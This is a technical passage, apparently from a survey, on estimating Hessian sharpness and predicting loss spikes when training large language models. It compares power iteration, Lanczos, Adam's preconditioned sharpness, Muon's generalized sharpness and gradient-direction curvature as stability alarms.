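Power iteration converges to the eigenvector whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value. If the top eigenvalue is 250 and the bottom one is −300, v turns toward the bottom eigenvector because that component grows faster, and the estimate approaches −300. This is still a valid lower bound on the sharpness, but it can't trigger an alarm set at a positive threshold.

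A negative eigenvalue can pull the estimate well below the largest positive eigenvalue even when it is smaller in magnitude. With eigenvalues of 250 and −240 and equal initial components along their eigenvectors, the Rayleigh quotient after five multiplications by the Hessian is only 54.

A program that reports the length of Hv instead of the Rayleigh quotient can raise a false alarm. Length is never negative, so if the search settles on an eigenvalue of −300, the program reports 300 and raises an alarm even if the sharpness is 150.

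How often this happens seems to depend on the model and the data. *There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape* (2022) found that in small image classifiers the positive eigenvalues were always larger in magnitude than the negative ones. *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment* (2024) reports that power iteration returned a negative eigenvalue in rare cases. Granziol's estimates for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model include values as low as −82,000.

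That last result may be due more to the measurement than to training. Granziol also examined Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model with public training data. The negative eigenvalues disappeared on a larger sample of that training data, but large ones remained on text from another dataset. The DeepSeek measurement used public text collections, and nobody outside the company knows how closely they match the training data. A monitor on a live run measures the loss that the optimizer is reducing, so it may find strong negative curvature less often if it uses enough data.

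Computing Hv + sv instead of Hv solves this problem by adding a constant s to every eigenvalue without changing the eigenvectors. With eigenvalues of 250, 100 and −300, a shift of 100 gives 350, 200 and −200, so power iteration finds the top one. Subtracting 100 from the result restores the true value. Convergence is slower, because each product increases the top component relative to the second by a factor of only 1.75, compared with 2.5 if there were no negative eigenvalue and no shift. A shift below 25 would be too small to help, and the right size depends on the bottom eigenvalue, which isn't known in advance. The monitor can estimate it by first running power iteration until it converges to −300, then shift by 300, but this reduces the factor to 1.375.

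Lanczos needs no shift. Adding a constant to all the eigenvalues doesn't change the set of combinations it searches, and it picks the highest Rayleigh quotient in that set, however large the negative eigenvalues are in magnitude. This is a good reason to prefer Lanczos when memory allows.

### Reusing the last direction

Ramasinghe and colleagues can use only about five power iterations per training step because they start from the direction found at the previous step, which they call a warm start. The Hessian changes little in one step, so that direction is probably still close to the sharpest.

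To test the assumption, they computed the exact Hessian of a 4-layer transformer at every training step and measured how far the top eigenvector turned. The angle was usually below 0.1 radian (5.7 degrees), with rare outliers. In the example with eigenvalues 250 and 100, an angle of 0.1 radian makes the estimate only 1.5 too low before any multiplications. After four multiplications, it is about 0.001 too low, whereas an estimate started from a random vector in a billion dimensions would still be 100.

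They then compared the estimates with the exact curvature of a 4-layer model, using five random seeds. The warm-started search was accurate with about five iterations. The cold start, which began from a random vector at each training step, had a larger error even with 20 or more iterations, partly because its estimates were occasionally very wrong. This is good evidence that warm starting works in ordinary conditions, but only for a model small enough that its exact curvature can be computed. They did not check the estimates this way in their runs with 640 million to 3 billion parameters.

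This use of power iteration in deep learning is older than Ramasinghe and colleagues believed when they described it as unexplored. The 2024 paper on Jacobian alignment observed that one to three iterations usually suffice because the eigenvectors change slowly. In the early 1990s, LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter, in *Automatic Learning Rate Maximization by On-Line Estimation of the Hessian's Eigenvectors*, kept a running average of Hessian-vector products, each computed from one training example. On a network with 1,278 free parameters, the method came within 10 percent of the top eigenvalue after fewer than 200 examples. Keeping part of the old vector in the average acts like a shift, so the method finds only positive eigenvalues.

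Besides the mistaken upper limit on the shortfall, the accuracy guarantee of Ramasinghe and colleagues has a second flaw. It assumes that each product shrinks the misalignment by a factor of λ₂/λ₁, which is too optimistic if a negative eigenvalue is larger in size than λ₂. If λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value, a correct limit after t multiplications is

shortfall ≤ (λ₁ − λₙ) × ρ²ᵗ × tan²a

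where a is the starting angle and ρ is the second-largest absolute value divided by λ₁. With eigenvalues of 250, 100 and −200, suppose the starting vector leans 0.1 radian toward the last of the three eigenvectors. After four multiplications the true shortfall is about 0.76, while the printed limit is 0.001. The printed limit is wrong by a factor of more than 700, yet an error of 0.76 in 250 is harmless. The mistakes matter only when the starting angle is large.

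### When a new direction overtakes the old one

The starting angle becomes large when a different direction becomes the sharpest. Suppose the monitor has been tracking a direction with a curvature of 190, below a threshold of 200. The curvature along another direction then jumps to 285, 1.5 times as much. The tracked vector's component along this new direction is a thousandth of the vector's length.

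Each product multiplies the new component by 1.5 relative to the old one. The two are equal after t products, where 0.001 × 1.5ᵗ = 1, so t is about 17. At five products per training step, this takes more than three steps.

| Training step after the jump | Products so far | Reading | True sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 190.0 | 285 |
| 2 | 10 | 190.1 | 285 |
| 3 | 15 | 197.5 | 285 |
| 4 | 20 | 268.9 | 285 |
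| 5 | 25 | 284.7 | 285 |

The estimate is furthest below the true curvature just after the curvature surges, when an alarm would be most useful. With a learning rate of 0.01, the error along the new direction grows by a factor of 1.85 at every step. It takes about 22 steps to grow a millionfold, so a three-step delay is acceptable.

The delay is too long if the monitor runs less often. It depends on the number of measurements, so a monitor that computes five products once every 100 steps would first give a reading above 200 about 300 steps after the first measurement that could have caught the jump. Under the quadratic approximation, the run would have diverged long before then. Five finite-difference products take ten gradient computations, so measuring at every step on the same data makes training take about eleven times as long, while measuring every 100 steps adds only about 10 percent.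 A monitor could also reduce the computation by using a small part of each minibatch, but then the reading may no longer be a lower bound on the full-batch sharpness.

The delay depends on the assumed overlap of 0.001. With an overlap of 0.1, about six products are enough. A monitor that has tracked the old direction very accurately may have a much smaller overlap. While the other direction still has a curvature of 100 and the tracked direction has 190, five products shrink the estimate's component along the other direction by a factor of about 25. Only the rotation of the eigenvectors between steps, rounding and sampling noise restore some of that component.

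Some optional features in the algorithm of Ramasinghe and colleagues make the delay longer. One stops the search when the estimate changes little, but in the table the estimate hardly changes during the first ten products. If the search stops after two products at each training step, the 17 products take nine steps. Another feature, the "cosine guard", restores the old vector if the first product turns it by more than about 84 degrees. The guard is meant to prevent erratic jumps, but an extremely sharp new direction can also cause such a turn. For example, if the old curvature is 20, the new one is 10,000 and the overlap is 0.03, the guard discards the progress from the first product.

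A fresh random vector can find a new sharp direction sooner than the tracked vector because it isn't already aligned with the old one. In a model with a billion parameters, with the other eigenvalues at 100, a random start gives a reading above 200 on its 11th product, while the tracked vector needs 16. The random vector must carry over from one training step to the next, since one restarted every five products would never reach that reading. It must still be restarted occasionally, or it will also converge to the old direction. Running it alongside the tracked vector doubles the computation.

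Another remedy is to track several vectors, a method that Martinsson and Tropp call subspace iteration. The program multiplies each vector by the Hessian, makes the vectors perpendicular again, and finds the highest Rayleigh quotient among their combinations. If two vectors already follow the directions with curvatures 190 and 100, and the second curvature rises to 285, the estimate becomes 285 at once. LeCun and colleagues proposed tracking several eigenvectors this way and noted that the computation grows in proportion to their number. Martinsson and Tropp say that modern hardware can sometimes multiply a block of vectors in little more time than it takes to multiply one, though finite differences need two new gradients for each vector. A block covers only the directions its vectors span, and without a shift, some of those vectors can converge to directions of strong negative curvature.

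Running Lanczos from the tracked vector takes almost no extra computation. If that vector contained only the old direction and a thousandth of the new one, Lanczos would find the new direction's curvature of 285 with two exact products, because it immediately separates the part of Hv that is not along v. That part has a length of only 0.095, compared with 190 for the whole product. Errors of 1 percent, typical of bfloat16, have a length of 1.9 and would hide it, so Lanczos would need more products to recover the new direction. In 32-bit arithmetic the error is around 0.002, which is small enough for that part to remain detectable.

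### Attention kernels, sharded models and low precision

The second backward pass is difficult to run with the standard software for training large language models. FlashAttention, for example, is a fused kernel, a single GPU program that computes the attention layers without storing the full table of attention scores. Kalra and colleagues note that such kernels typically have no code for second derivatives, which is one reason they prefer a measure that needs only forward passes. Granziol switches FlashAttention off while computing the Hessian-vector product, which works but means storing the full tables again.

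Sharding causes another difficulty. A model with tens of billions of parameters doesn't fit on one GPU, so training systems split the parameters across GPUs and combine the gradients. Granziol explains that two common systems, FSDP and ZeRO, combine the gradients outside the record of operations and then delete them, so a second backward pass has nothing to follow. *HessFormer* instead places different layers on different GPUs, which preserves the record but leaves most GPUs idle at any moment.

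Finite differences avoid both obstacles because they use only ordinary gradients. Each GPU shifts its own share of the parameters, and the training system computes the gradients as usual. For a 32-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, Granziol and Juarev report that one Hessian-vector product takes 22 seconds, compared with 90 seconds using *HessFormer*. The speed of a real monitor would depend on how much data each product uses.

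The remaining limit is precision. *Numerical stability*, a guide to a software library for Hessian computations, gives a realistic error of 1 to 5 percent for a bfloat16 product and three to five times as much for Lanczos eigenvalues. It describes this as accurate enough for following trends, such as a rise in sharpness during training, but recommends 64-bit numbers on a smaller problem when the exact value matters. A stability alarm depends on the exact value, and even at the low end of those figures, the Lanczos error is 3 to 5 percent in either direction. With a threshold of 200, a reading of 205 could come from a sharpness of 197, so an alarm this close to the threshold does not prove that the run has crossed it.

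## Momentum, Adam and Muon change the matrix and the threshold

Comparing the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with 2/η is the right test for plain gradient descent, but most people train large language models with AdamW, and a growing number use Muon. Under either optimizer, a run can become unstable while this eigenvalue is far below 2/η, or train normally while it is far above. Momentum changes the threshold, and Adam's per-parameter step sizes change the matrix whose largest eigenvalue should be compared with it. Muon needs a different measure of curvature because its step is not a fixed matrix times the gradient.

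### Momentum

Momentum moves the parameters along a running average of recent gradients. In the averaged form, which Adam uses, each step computes

new m = b × old m + (1 − b) × gradient

new x = x − η × new m

where b is a number between 0 and 1, typically 0.9. On the one-parameter valley ½λx² the gradient is λx. The previous step was −η × old m, so η × old m equals xₜ₋₁ − xₜ. Substituting this removes m and leaves a recursion with three terms:

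xₜ₊₁ = (1 + b − η(1 − b)λ) xₜ − b xₜ₋₁

Its solutions are combinations of powers rᵗ, where r solves

r² − (1 + b − η(1 − b)λ) r + b = 0

The error shrinks if both roots are smaller than 1 in size. Their product is always b. As λ rises from zero, the roots eventually become real and negative and move apart, and the run becomes unstable when the larger one reaches −1. Setting r = −1 gives η(1 − b)λ = 2(1 + b), so the stability threshold is

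(2/η) × (1 + b)/(1 − b)

This is 38/η at b = 0.9 and 78/η at b = 0.95. At the threshold the gradient flips sign at every step, and averaging an alternating gradient multiplies its size by (1 − b)/(1 + b), which is 1/19 at b = 0.9. The steps across the valley are then 19 times smaller than they would be without momentum, so the valley can be 19 times sharper before training becomes unstable.

The threshold depends on which version of momentum the software uses. The unaveraged form adds the whole gradient to b × m, which multiplies the steps by 1/(1 − b) and lowers the threshold to (2 + 2b)/η. Nesterov momentum computes the gradient at a point further along the current direction of travel. Its unaveraged form has a threshold of (2 + 2b)/((1 + 2b)η), which is lower than the threshold without momentum.

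| Method | Threshold | At a learning rate of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 2/η | 200 |
| Averaged momentum, b = 0.9 | 38/η | 3,800 |
| Averaged momentum, b = 0.95 | 78/η | 7,800 |
| Unaveraged momentum, b = 0.9 | 3.8/η | 380 |
| Unaveraged Nesterov momentum, b = 0.9 | 1.36/η | 136 |

Confusing the two common forms at b = 0.9 puts the alarm off by a factor of ten.

Momentum also shortens the time between crossing the threshold and the damage. With averaged momentum at b = 0.9, the root with the larger magnitude is about −1.17 at 1 percent above the threshold, so the error grows by 17 percent a step. It reaches a million times its initial size in about 90 steps, compared with about 700 for plain gradient descent.

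Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step, lowers the threshold slightly. Kalra and colleagues show that one subtracts the decay strength γ from 2/η before multiplying by the momentum factor:

(2/η − γ) × (1 + b)/(1 − b)

With a learning rate of 0.0003, b = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, this lowers the threshold of about 126,667 by 1.9, which is too small a change to matter given the accuracy of any curvature estimate.

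### Adam's preconditioned sharpness

Adam keeps a second running average, v, of each parameter's squared gradient, and divides that parameter's step by √v + ε. The constant ε is tiny and prevents division by zero. Parameters with small recent gradients therefore take larger steps than they would under plain momentum. (AdamW is Adam with weight decay.)

Let P be the diagonal matrix with the values √v + ε on its diagonal, which researchers call the preconditioner. If P stays fixed, one can rescale each parameter by the square root of its entry in P, and in the new coordinates Adam is ordinary averaged momentum. The Hessian in those coordinates is

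G = P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2)

The largest eigenvalue of G is the preconditioned sharpness, and the momentum threshold applies to it. At b = 0.9, a run is unstable on the quadratic approximation when the preconditioned sharpness exceeds 38/η. (Adam also corrects its averages for having started at zero. In the first few dozen steps this enlarges the momentum term and lowers the threshold.)

If all four entries of a two-parameter Hessian are 1, the sharpness is 2. If P has diagonal entries 1 and 0.01, the rows of G are (1, 10) and (10, 100), so the preconditioned sharpness is 101.

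The size of P determines how wrong a monitor of the plain Hessian is. Suppose the learning rate is 0.0003, so the monitor's threshold of 2/η is about 6,667, and all the entries of P are equal. If they are 0.00001, the run becomes unstable at a sharpness of about 1.3, and the monitor gives no warning. If they are 1, the run is stable up to a sharpness of about 126,667, and the monitor gives a false alarm at about a twentieth of that.

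The Rayleigh quotient carries over to the new matrix. For a direction u in the original parameters it becomes

uᵀHu / uᵀPu

In *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026) write the preconditioned sharpness as the maximum of this quotient over all directions. Any single direction therefore gives a lower bound, as before. Only the denominator changes, so a monitor that has already computed Hu for the plain Hessian needs no further Hessian-vector product. However, the directions that maximize the two quotients can be very different. In the example, the plain quotient is highest along (1, 1), where the new one is only about 4. The new quotient reaches 101 only along (1, 100). Ramasinghe and colleagues therefore run their power iteration on G itself, which takes one Hessian-vector product and two rescalings that take little compute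 per iteration.

Because G is symmetric, its Rayleigh quotient cannot exceed its largest eigenvalue. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the matrix P⁻¹H, which has the same eigenvalues as G but is not symmetric, so its ordinary Rayleigh quotient can exceed its largest eigenvalue. In the example, the quotient is 120.6 along the direction (1, 2), although the largest eigenvalue is 101. The paper also multiplies the matrix by (1 − b)/(1 + b) and compares the result with 2/η. This describes the same crossing, but combining the matrix from one convention with the threshold from the other gives an error of a factor of 19 at b = 0.9.

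There is good experimental evidence for this pair of matrix and threshold. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with full-batch Adam and found that the preconditioned sharpness typically rises to 38/η and stays there, while the plain sharpness keeps rising. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that this is one reason Adam is so forgiving, since only the preconditioned sharpness has to stay near the threshold and Adam can adapt to sharper regions through P. The pattern also appears in minibatch training. When Kalra and colleagues trained a GPT-style model with about 100 million parameters on roughly a million tokens per step, its preconditioned sharpness rose to the AdamW threshold and then oscillated around it.

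### Treating the preconditioner as frozen

The derivation holds P constant, although Adam updates it at every step. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* calls the simplified optimizer "frozen Adam", and the proofs of Kalra and colleagues and of Bai and colleagues rest on the same approximation. The usual defense is that v changes slowly. Its update is

new v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × gradient²

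and with the default β₂ of 0.999, v averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps, while momentum at b = 0.9 averages over about 10.

With β₂ = 0.95, a common choice for language models, v averages over only about 20 steps, so the argument is much weaker. The threshold still seems to hold, since Kalra and colleagues used 0.95 in the run just described. But if β₂ is zero and there is no momentum, Adam uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every parameter by the same distance. Islamov and colleagues found that the preconditioned threshold no longer describes training when β₂ is that small.

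Even if the Hessian doesn't change, Adam's update rule also limits how fast the preconditioned sharpness can rise. Each v can fall by at most a factor of β₂ per step, so each entry of P falls by at most a factor of √β₂, and the preconditioned sharpness rises by at most a factor of 1/√β₂ (ignoring bias correction in the early steps). Over 100 steps, the maximum rise is about 5 percent with β₂ = 0.999 and a factor of about 13 with β₂ = 0.95. A monitor that measures the sharpness every 100 steps can therefore follow the effect of a falling v when β₂ = 0.999, but could easily miss a threshold crossing when β₂ = 0.95.

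### Instability on a loss of constant curvature

A falling v is enough to make Adam unstable. Bai and colleagues show this on the loss ½θ², whose curvature is 1 everywhere. Gradient descent converges on it at any learning rate below 2, but Adam with b = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99 fails at learning rates far below 2, where the loss falls steadily for a long time and then rises sharply.

The gradient here is θ, so it shrinks as Adam approaches the minimum. Once the squared gradient is much smaller than v, the second term in the update of v is negligible, and v decays by a factor of 0.99 each step. The preconditioned sharpness is 1/√v, so it rises, and it crosses 38/η when η/√v reaches 38. In the experiments, this ratio was close to 38 just before the loss rose, whatever the learning rate. With a smaller learning rate, v has to fall further before the loss spikes, but the spike still happens.

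After the crossing, the gradient grows again, but v keeps falling for as long as the squared gradient is below it, however fast the gradient is growing. In the run that Bai and colleagues describe in detail, the preconditioned sharpness crossed the threshold at step 782, and v went on decaying until step 845. If v is multiplied by 0.99 at each step, 63 steps of decay raise the preconditioned sharpness by about 37 percent. By the momentum recursion, when the preconditioned sharpness is that far above the threshold, the error triples with every step. The gradient then became large enough to push v up, which shortened the steps. The preconditioned sharpness dropped below the threshold, and the loss recovered.

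The sharpness was 1 before, during and after the spike, so a monitor of the plain Hessian would have given no warning, even with a perfect estimate.

Crossing the threshold leads to a spike because v lags behind the gradient. With b = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, v followed the gradient closely, and the run settled into small oscillations near the threshold. Gradually lowering the learning rate does not reliably keep Adam below the threshold. Bai and colleagues prove that without momentum, and with β₂ close enough to 1, Adam on this loss eventually violates the stability condition even if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to the step number raised to a power between −1 and 0.

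A larger ε can prevent the instability. No entry of P can be smaller than ε, so the preconditioned sharpness is at most the sharpness divided by ε. At b = 0.9, it stays below the threshold if ε is more than η/38 times the sharpness. For a sharpness of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, an ε above about 0.000026 is enough, while the default is 0.00000001. But wherever ε is larger than √v, Adam loses the per-parameter scaling that people use it for.

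The same sequence occurs in a real network. Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer network with β₂ = 0.999 and computed its plain and preconditioned sharpness. The plain sharpness soon leveled off, but the preconditioned sharpness kept climbing as v fell and crossed the threshold at epoch 179. The loss spiked at epoch 184 and began to fall again at epoch 206. Each epoch in this full-batch run is one step, so monitoring the preconditioned sharpness would have given five steps of warning. Raising ε to 0.1 at the start of the spike removed the spike.

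Bai and colleagues call the lag the root cause of loss spikes in Adam, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Their proofs cover one parameter and a quadratic loss, and they acknowledge that in large models the lag and the shape of the loss probably act together. Lowering β₂ from 0.999 did reduce the number of spikes in a 187-million-parameter language model. But many recent language models already use 0.95 or less, so the lag is less likely to explain spikes in those runs.

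### Muon's generalized sharpness

Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix rather than a list of numbers, so the gradient for those weights is also a matrix. The gradient's singular values measure how strongly it stretches in different directions. Muon keeps the directions and sets every nonzero singular value to 1 (practical versions do this approximately), so doubling the gradient leaves the step unchanged. Since the step is not proportional to the gradient, the eigenvalue argument does not apply, and no fixed P makes it apply.

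Islamov and colleagues replace the largest eigenvalue with a generalized sharpness:

S = maximum over all directions d of dᵀHd / ‖d‖²

‖d‖ is the measure of length that matches the optimizer. S is the sharpness when ‖d‖ is the ordinary length and the preconditioned sharpness when it is √(dᵀPd). For Muon, ‖d‖ is the largest singular value among the weight-matrix blocks of d. Muon's steps do not get shorter as the gradient shrinks, so one divides S by the sum of the gradient's singular values and compares the result, the normalized generalized sharpness, with 2/η. This value rises when gradients shrink even if the Hessian does not change, much as the preconditioned sharpness does under Adam.

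The plain sharpness is a poor guide to S. A model with 130 million parameters, described below, has 84 weight matrices that Muon updates, each with up to 768 nonzero singular values. A direction whose largest singular value is 1 can therefore have a squared ordinary length of up to 84 × 768 = 64,512, so S can be anywhere from 1 to 64,512 times the sharpness of that part of the model. In an image classifier that Islamov and colleagues trained with spectral gradient descent, a close relative of Muon, S settled near 2/η while the plain sharpness stayed far below 2/η throughout.

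Here, unlike in gradient descent, a correct reading of S above 2/η does not prove that the run is unstable, even on a quadratic loss. Islamov and colleagues prove that on a quadratic with only positive curvature, an unnormalized optimizer converges from any starting point if S is below 2/η. Above 2/η, they prove divergence only from special starting points, whereas gradient descent diverges from almost every starting point. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (2026) shows that for some measures of length, different directions can have different thresholds, so at one learning rate some starting points lead to convergence and others to divergence.

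Estimating S is also harder than finding an eigenvalue. There is no formula for the maximum, and power iteration and Lanczos do not apply. Islamov and colleagues use a search called Frank-Wolfe:

1. Choose a random direction d and scale it so that ‖d‖ = 1.
2. Compute the Hessian-vector product Hd.
3. Set the nonzero singular values of each matrix in Hd to 1, as Muon does with the gradient.
4. Move d part of the way toward the result, and return to step 2.

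After a fixed number of rounds, the program records dᵀHd / ‖d‖², then restarts from other random directions and reports the highest value. Each value is a lower bound on S, for the same reason as before. But the search can get stuck at a local maximum, and no theorem like Tropp's limits how far below S the result can be. Islamov and colleagues found that the number of restarts made little difference, at least for spectral gradient descent.

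Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, applied this search to a 130-million-parameter language model that they trained without momentum at four peak learning rates. They used three starts of 50 rounds each. Five starts of 100 rounds changed the estimates by less than 1 percent at the checkpoints they tried. They note that this does not prove the search found the maximum, because a longer search can get stuck in the same place.

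The search is far too slow for a live monitor. Each of its 150 products covers 2,048 text sequences, or 64 times the training minibatch. If a product takes as long as two gradients, one search takes about as long as 19,200 training steps, almost half the run.

In all four runs, the estimated normalized generalized sharpness approached 2/η while the learning rate was constant. So the edge of stability seems to occur with Muon in language-model training too. An alarm set at 2/η would have been sounding, or close to it, for much of these four healthy runs.

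When gradient descent runs on a one-parameter quadratic, the loss stops falling at the same curvature where each step exactly reverses the one before and the run is about to become unstable. In the Muon runs, these events did not coincide. The average step almost stopped lowering the loss well before the generalized sharpness reached 2/η, although the loss still fell over longer stretches. Successive steps were nearly perpendicular, with a median cosine between −0.03 and −0.05, where exact reversal would be −1. Chen and colleagues call this a "split edge of stability". At 1 billion parameters they again found that the average step barely changed the loss, but in those runs they tracked the loss and the steps, not the generalized sharpness.

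Doubling the learning rate from 0.04 to 0.08 at step 7,000 made the next Muon step raise the loss by 0.13 on average. Within 1,000 steps, the average change in loss per step was back near zero, and this branch finished with a lower validation loss than the one that stayed at 0.04. With only one run per setting, this result doesn't justify doubling learning rates, but it shows that a step size well past the point where the loss rises doesn't always ruin a run.

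These measurements don't fully cover Muon as engineers use it, for two reasons. First, the momentum factor (1 + b)/(1 − b) comes from a recursion that is linear in the gradient. Muon's step is not linear in the gradient, so nobody has derived a threshold for Muon with momentum. When Chen and colleagues trained one model with a momentum of 0.95, its successive steps pointed in broadly the same direction, with a median cosine of 0.71. Second, Muon trains only part of the model. In the 130-million-parameter model, it updates 92 million parameters and AdamW updates the other 39 million. The generalized sharpness covers only Muon's parameters, with the rest held fixed, so it can miss an instability that starts among the AdamW parameters.

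## Curvature along the step the optimizer takes

A run can cross the stability threshold long before its loss rises, so Bai and colleagues predict loss spikes from the Rayleigh quotient along the gradient, which is the line gradient descent moves along. This quotient can be far below the sharpness, but it is a better guide to whether the next step will raise the loss.

### When one step raises the loss

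Gradient descent moves the parameters by −ηg. In the second-order expansion of the loss, that move gives

change in loss ≈ −η gᵀg + ½ η² gᵀHg

The first term is the gain from going downhill, and the second is the penalty for curvature. The penalty outweighs the gain when

gᵀHg / gᵀg > 2/η

The left side is the gradient-direction curvature. On a quadratic loss the expansion is exact, so a step raises the loss if and only if this curvature exceeds 2/η. Sharpness above 2/η means that the error along some direction will grow, but the loss as a whole may still fall on the next step.

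The two events can be far apart. Suppose the error on the quadratic with eigenvalues 20 and 1 starts at 1 along the gentle direction and 0.001 along the steep one. At a learning rate of 0.11, the threshold is about 18.2, so the sharpness of 20 exceeds it from the start.

| Step | Sharpness | Gradient-direction curvature | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.5000 |
| 10 | 20 | 3.6 | 0.0490 |
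| 15 | 20 | 15.4 | 0.0175 |
| 16 | 20 | 17.2 | 0.0154 |
| 17 | 20 | 18.3 | 0.0144 |
| 18 | 20 | 19.0 | 0.0146 |
| 25 | 20 | 20.0 | 0.0925 |

The curvature along the gradient passes 18.2 at step 17, and the next step is the first to increase the loss. A warning based on sharpness would have come 17 steps earlier.

The measured curvature rises because instability turns the gradient toward the steep direction. Each step multiplies the steep part of the gradient by −1.2 and the gentle part by 0.89, so the steep part grows by a factor of 1.35 relative to the gentle part. Gradient descent in effect runs a slow power iteration on its own gradient, whereas real power iteration would gain a factor of 20 with each Hessian-vector product. Bai and colleagues saw the same effect on a quadratic with 100 parameters and 10 unstable directions. When the loss spiked, the gradient pointed mostly along the most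 unstable direction.

On a real loss, the curvature changes during the step. Bai and colleagues prove that the condition stays exact if H is replaced with a weighted average of the Hessians along the step, with weights that decrease linearly to zero at the end of the step. Suppose the threshold is 200 and the curvature along the gradient rises evenly from 190 to 250 during the step. The weighted average is 210, so the loss rises even though the starting value was below the threshold. If the curvature instead falls evenly from 210 to 150, the average is 190 and the starting value gives a false alarm. Computing the average requires the curvature along the whole step, so in practice a monitor uses the starting value, which assumes the step is short.

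### Tests on networks with loss spikes

Bai and colleagues first tested the predictor on a two-layer network of width 20 that learned the function sin(x) + sin(4x) from 200 points. They used full-batch gradient descent, so each epoch was one step, and a learning rate of 0.08, which gives a threshold of 25. At epoch 416 the sharpness was already above 25, but the loss was still falling. The loss spiked at epoch 580, when the gradient-direction curvature also crossed 25. A warning based on sharpness would have come at least 164 steps before the spike, while one based on gradient-direction curvature would have come at the spike.

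The new measure still gave false alarms. Both measures were above the threshold in the first two epochs, but Bai and colleagues saw the loss fall rapidly without a spike. They suggest that the Hessian was changing too fast for the quadratic approximation to hold.

Under Adam, a network that learned the same function had seven spikes. The preconditioned sharpness exceeded the threshold at 10 time steps, but spikes occurred only when the gradient-direction curvature also exceeded it. The difference in timing is clearest in the larger network, where the preconditioned sharpness crossed the threshold at epoch 179, five epochs before the spike. The gradient-direction curvature crossed it at epoch 184, when the spike began, and so gave no advance warning.

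Bai and colleagues found the same coincidence in a network trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and in a convolutional network trained on 50 photographs, with three spikes in each.

A spike has to begin with a rise in the loss, and for plain gradient descent, the condition on gradient-direction curvature is the second-order formula for such a rise. This agreement therefore shows that the formula was accurate when the spike began, which is useful to know but unsurprising for a short step. The Adam results are more informative because the quotient that Bai and colleagues use for Adam is not the exact condition for a rise.

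Minibatches make the readings noisy. Bai and colleagues trained an 8-layer transformer with about 10 million parameters on 900,000 synthetic sequences, in batches of 2,048. The loss spiked seven times. The gradient-direction curvature exceeded the threshold at every spike, but it also exceeded it briefly at times when the loss did not spike. They therefore defined a "sustained" predictor, the lowest of the readings at steps t − 1, t and t + 1. It matched all seven spikes and gave no false alarms.

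That perfect score comes from the same run the rule was based on, so it is weak evidence of how the rule would do on a new run. The rule also uses measurements from later steps. If the curvature first exceeds the threshold at step 100 and stays above it, the sustained reading crosses at step 101 but can't be computed until step 102.

In their largest test, Bai and colleagues trained a language model with 187 million parameters and the LLaMA architecture on 100 billion tokens. With β₂ at 0.999, the run had several spikes. They examined one, between iterations 14,250 and 14,400, and found that the gradient-direction curvature rose above the threshold as the spike began. Because they examined only one spike and the iterations around it, we can't tell how often the alarm would miss a spike or how often it would have sounded during the rest of the run.

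The reading also does not show whether a spike is harmful. Bai and colleagues trained small transformers on 1,800 sequences, kept 200 for testing, and sorted the resulting spikes into four kinds. After a "neutral" spike, training and test losses resumed falling as before. After a "benign" one, the test loss improved quickly, and after a "malignant" one it stopped improving. After a "catastrophic" spike, neither loss recovered. The gradient-direction curvature exceeded the threshold in all four cases.

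### How much warning is left

A predictor that crosses its threshold as the spike begins gives about one step of warning, which is hard to use. Computing the curvature along the gradient requires a Hessian-vector product, which takes about as long as two gradient computations, while an ordinary training step requires only one gradient computation. If separate hardware computes the curvature while training continues, the loss will rise before the result is ready. Pausing training at every step to wait for the result would make the run take about three times as long.

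Intervening only at the crossing can still prevent a run from failing. In the Adam experiment, raising ε at the crossing, at epoch 184, removed the spike. Software can react that fast by shrinking or skipping the step, but an engineer or a half-hourly monitor like the one in *K2-Horizon* can't.

A lower alarm level gives a somewhat earlier warning but, as with sharpness, can cause false alarms. In the table's example, an alarm set at half the threshold would sound at step 13 instead of step 17, but it would also sound throughout a stable run where every eigenvalue is 15.

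The sharpness and the gradient-direction curvature are more useful together. At step 10 in the table, the sharpness shows that an unstable direction exists, and the gradient-direction curvature of 3.6 shows that the gradient has barely turned toward it. The gap between the two values indicates how far the instability has progressed. Measuring both takes more computation because the sharpness needs a separate search. That search could start from the gradient and reuse the product already computed for the gradient-direction curvature.

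### The right quotient for Adam

For Adam, Bai and colleagues compute the Rayleigh quotient along the gradient using the matrix P⁻¹H, scaled for momentum. Because this matrix is not symmetric, the quotient can exceed its largest eigenvalue, so a value above 2/η does not prove that the preconditioned sharpness is also above 2/η.

The correct form follows from the same expansion as before. Without momentum and with P held fixed, Adam's step is −ηP⁻¹g, and the loss changes by

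−η gᵀP⁻¹g + ½ η² gᵀP⁻¹HP⁻¹g

On a quadratic, it therefore rises exactly when

gᵀP⁻¹HP⁻¹g / gᵀP⁻¹g > 2/η

This is the Rayleigh quotient of the symmetric preconditioned Hessian G along the rescaled gradient P^(−1/2)g, so it cannot exceed the preconditioned sharpness. Computing it also takes only one Hessian-vector product, along P⁻¹g instead of g.

The difference can be large. For example, if all four entries of the Hessian are 1 and the diagonal entries of P are 1 and 0.01, the preconditioned sharpness is 101.

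| Gradient | Quotient with P⁻¹H | Symmetric quotient |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 101 | 101 |
| (1, 2) | 120.6 | 100.8 |
| (2, 1) | 61.2 | 100.0 |

If 2/η is 110, the non-symmetric quotient gives a false alarm for the gradient (1, 2), since the next step lowers the loss. If 2/η is 90, it fails to warn of a rise in the loss for the gradient (2, 1). The symmetric quotient gives the correct prediction in both cases. The non-symmetric quotient did coincide with the spikes in the experiments, perhaps because it rose so steeply there that its exact value hardly mattered. But the symmetric quotient is no harder to compute, and a proof supports its use.

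### Directional sharpness

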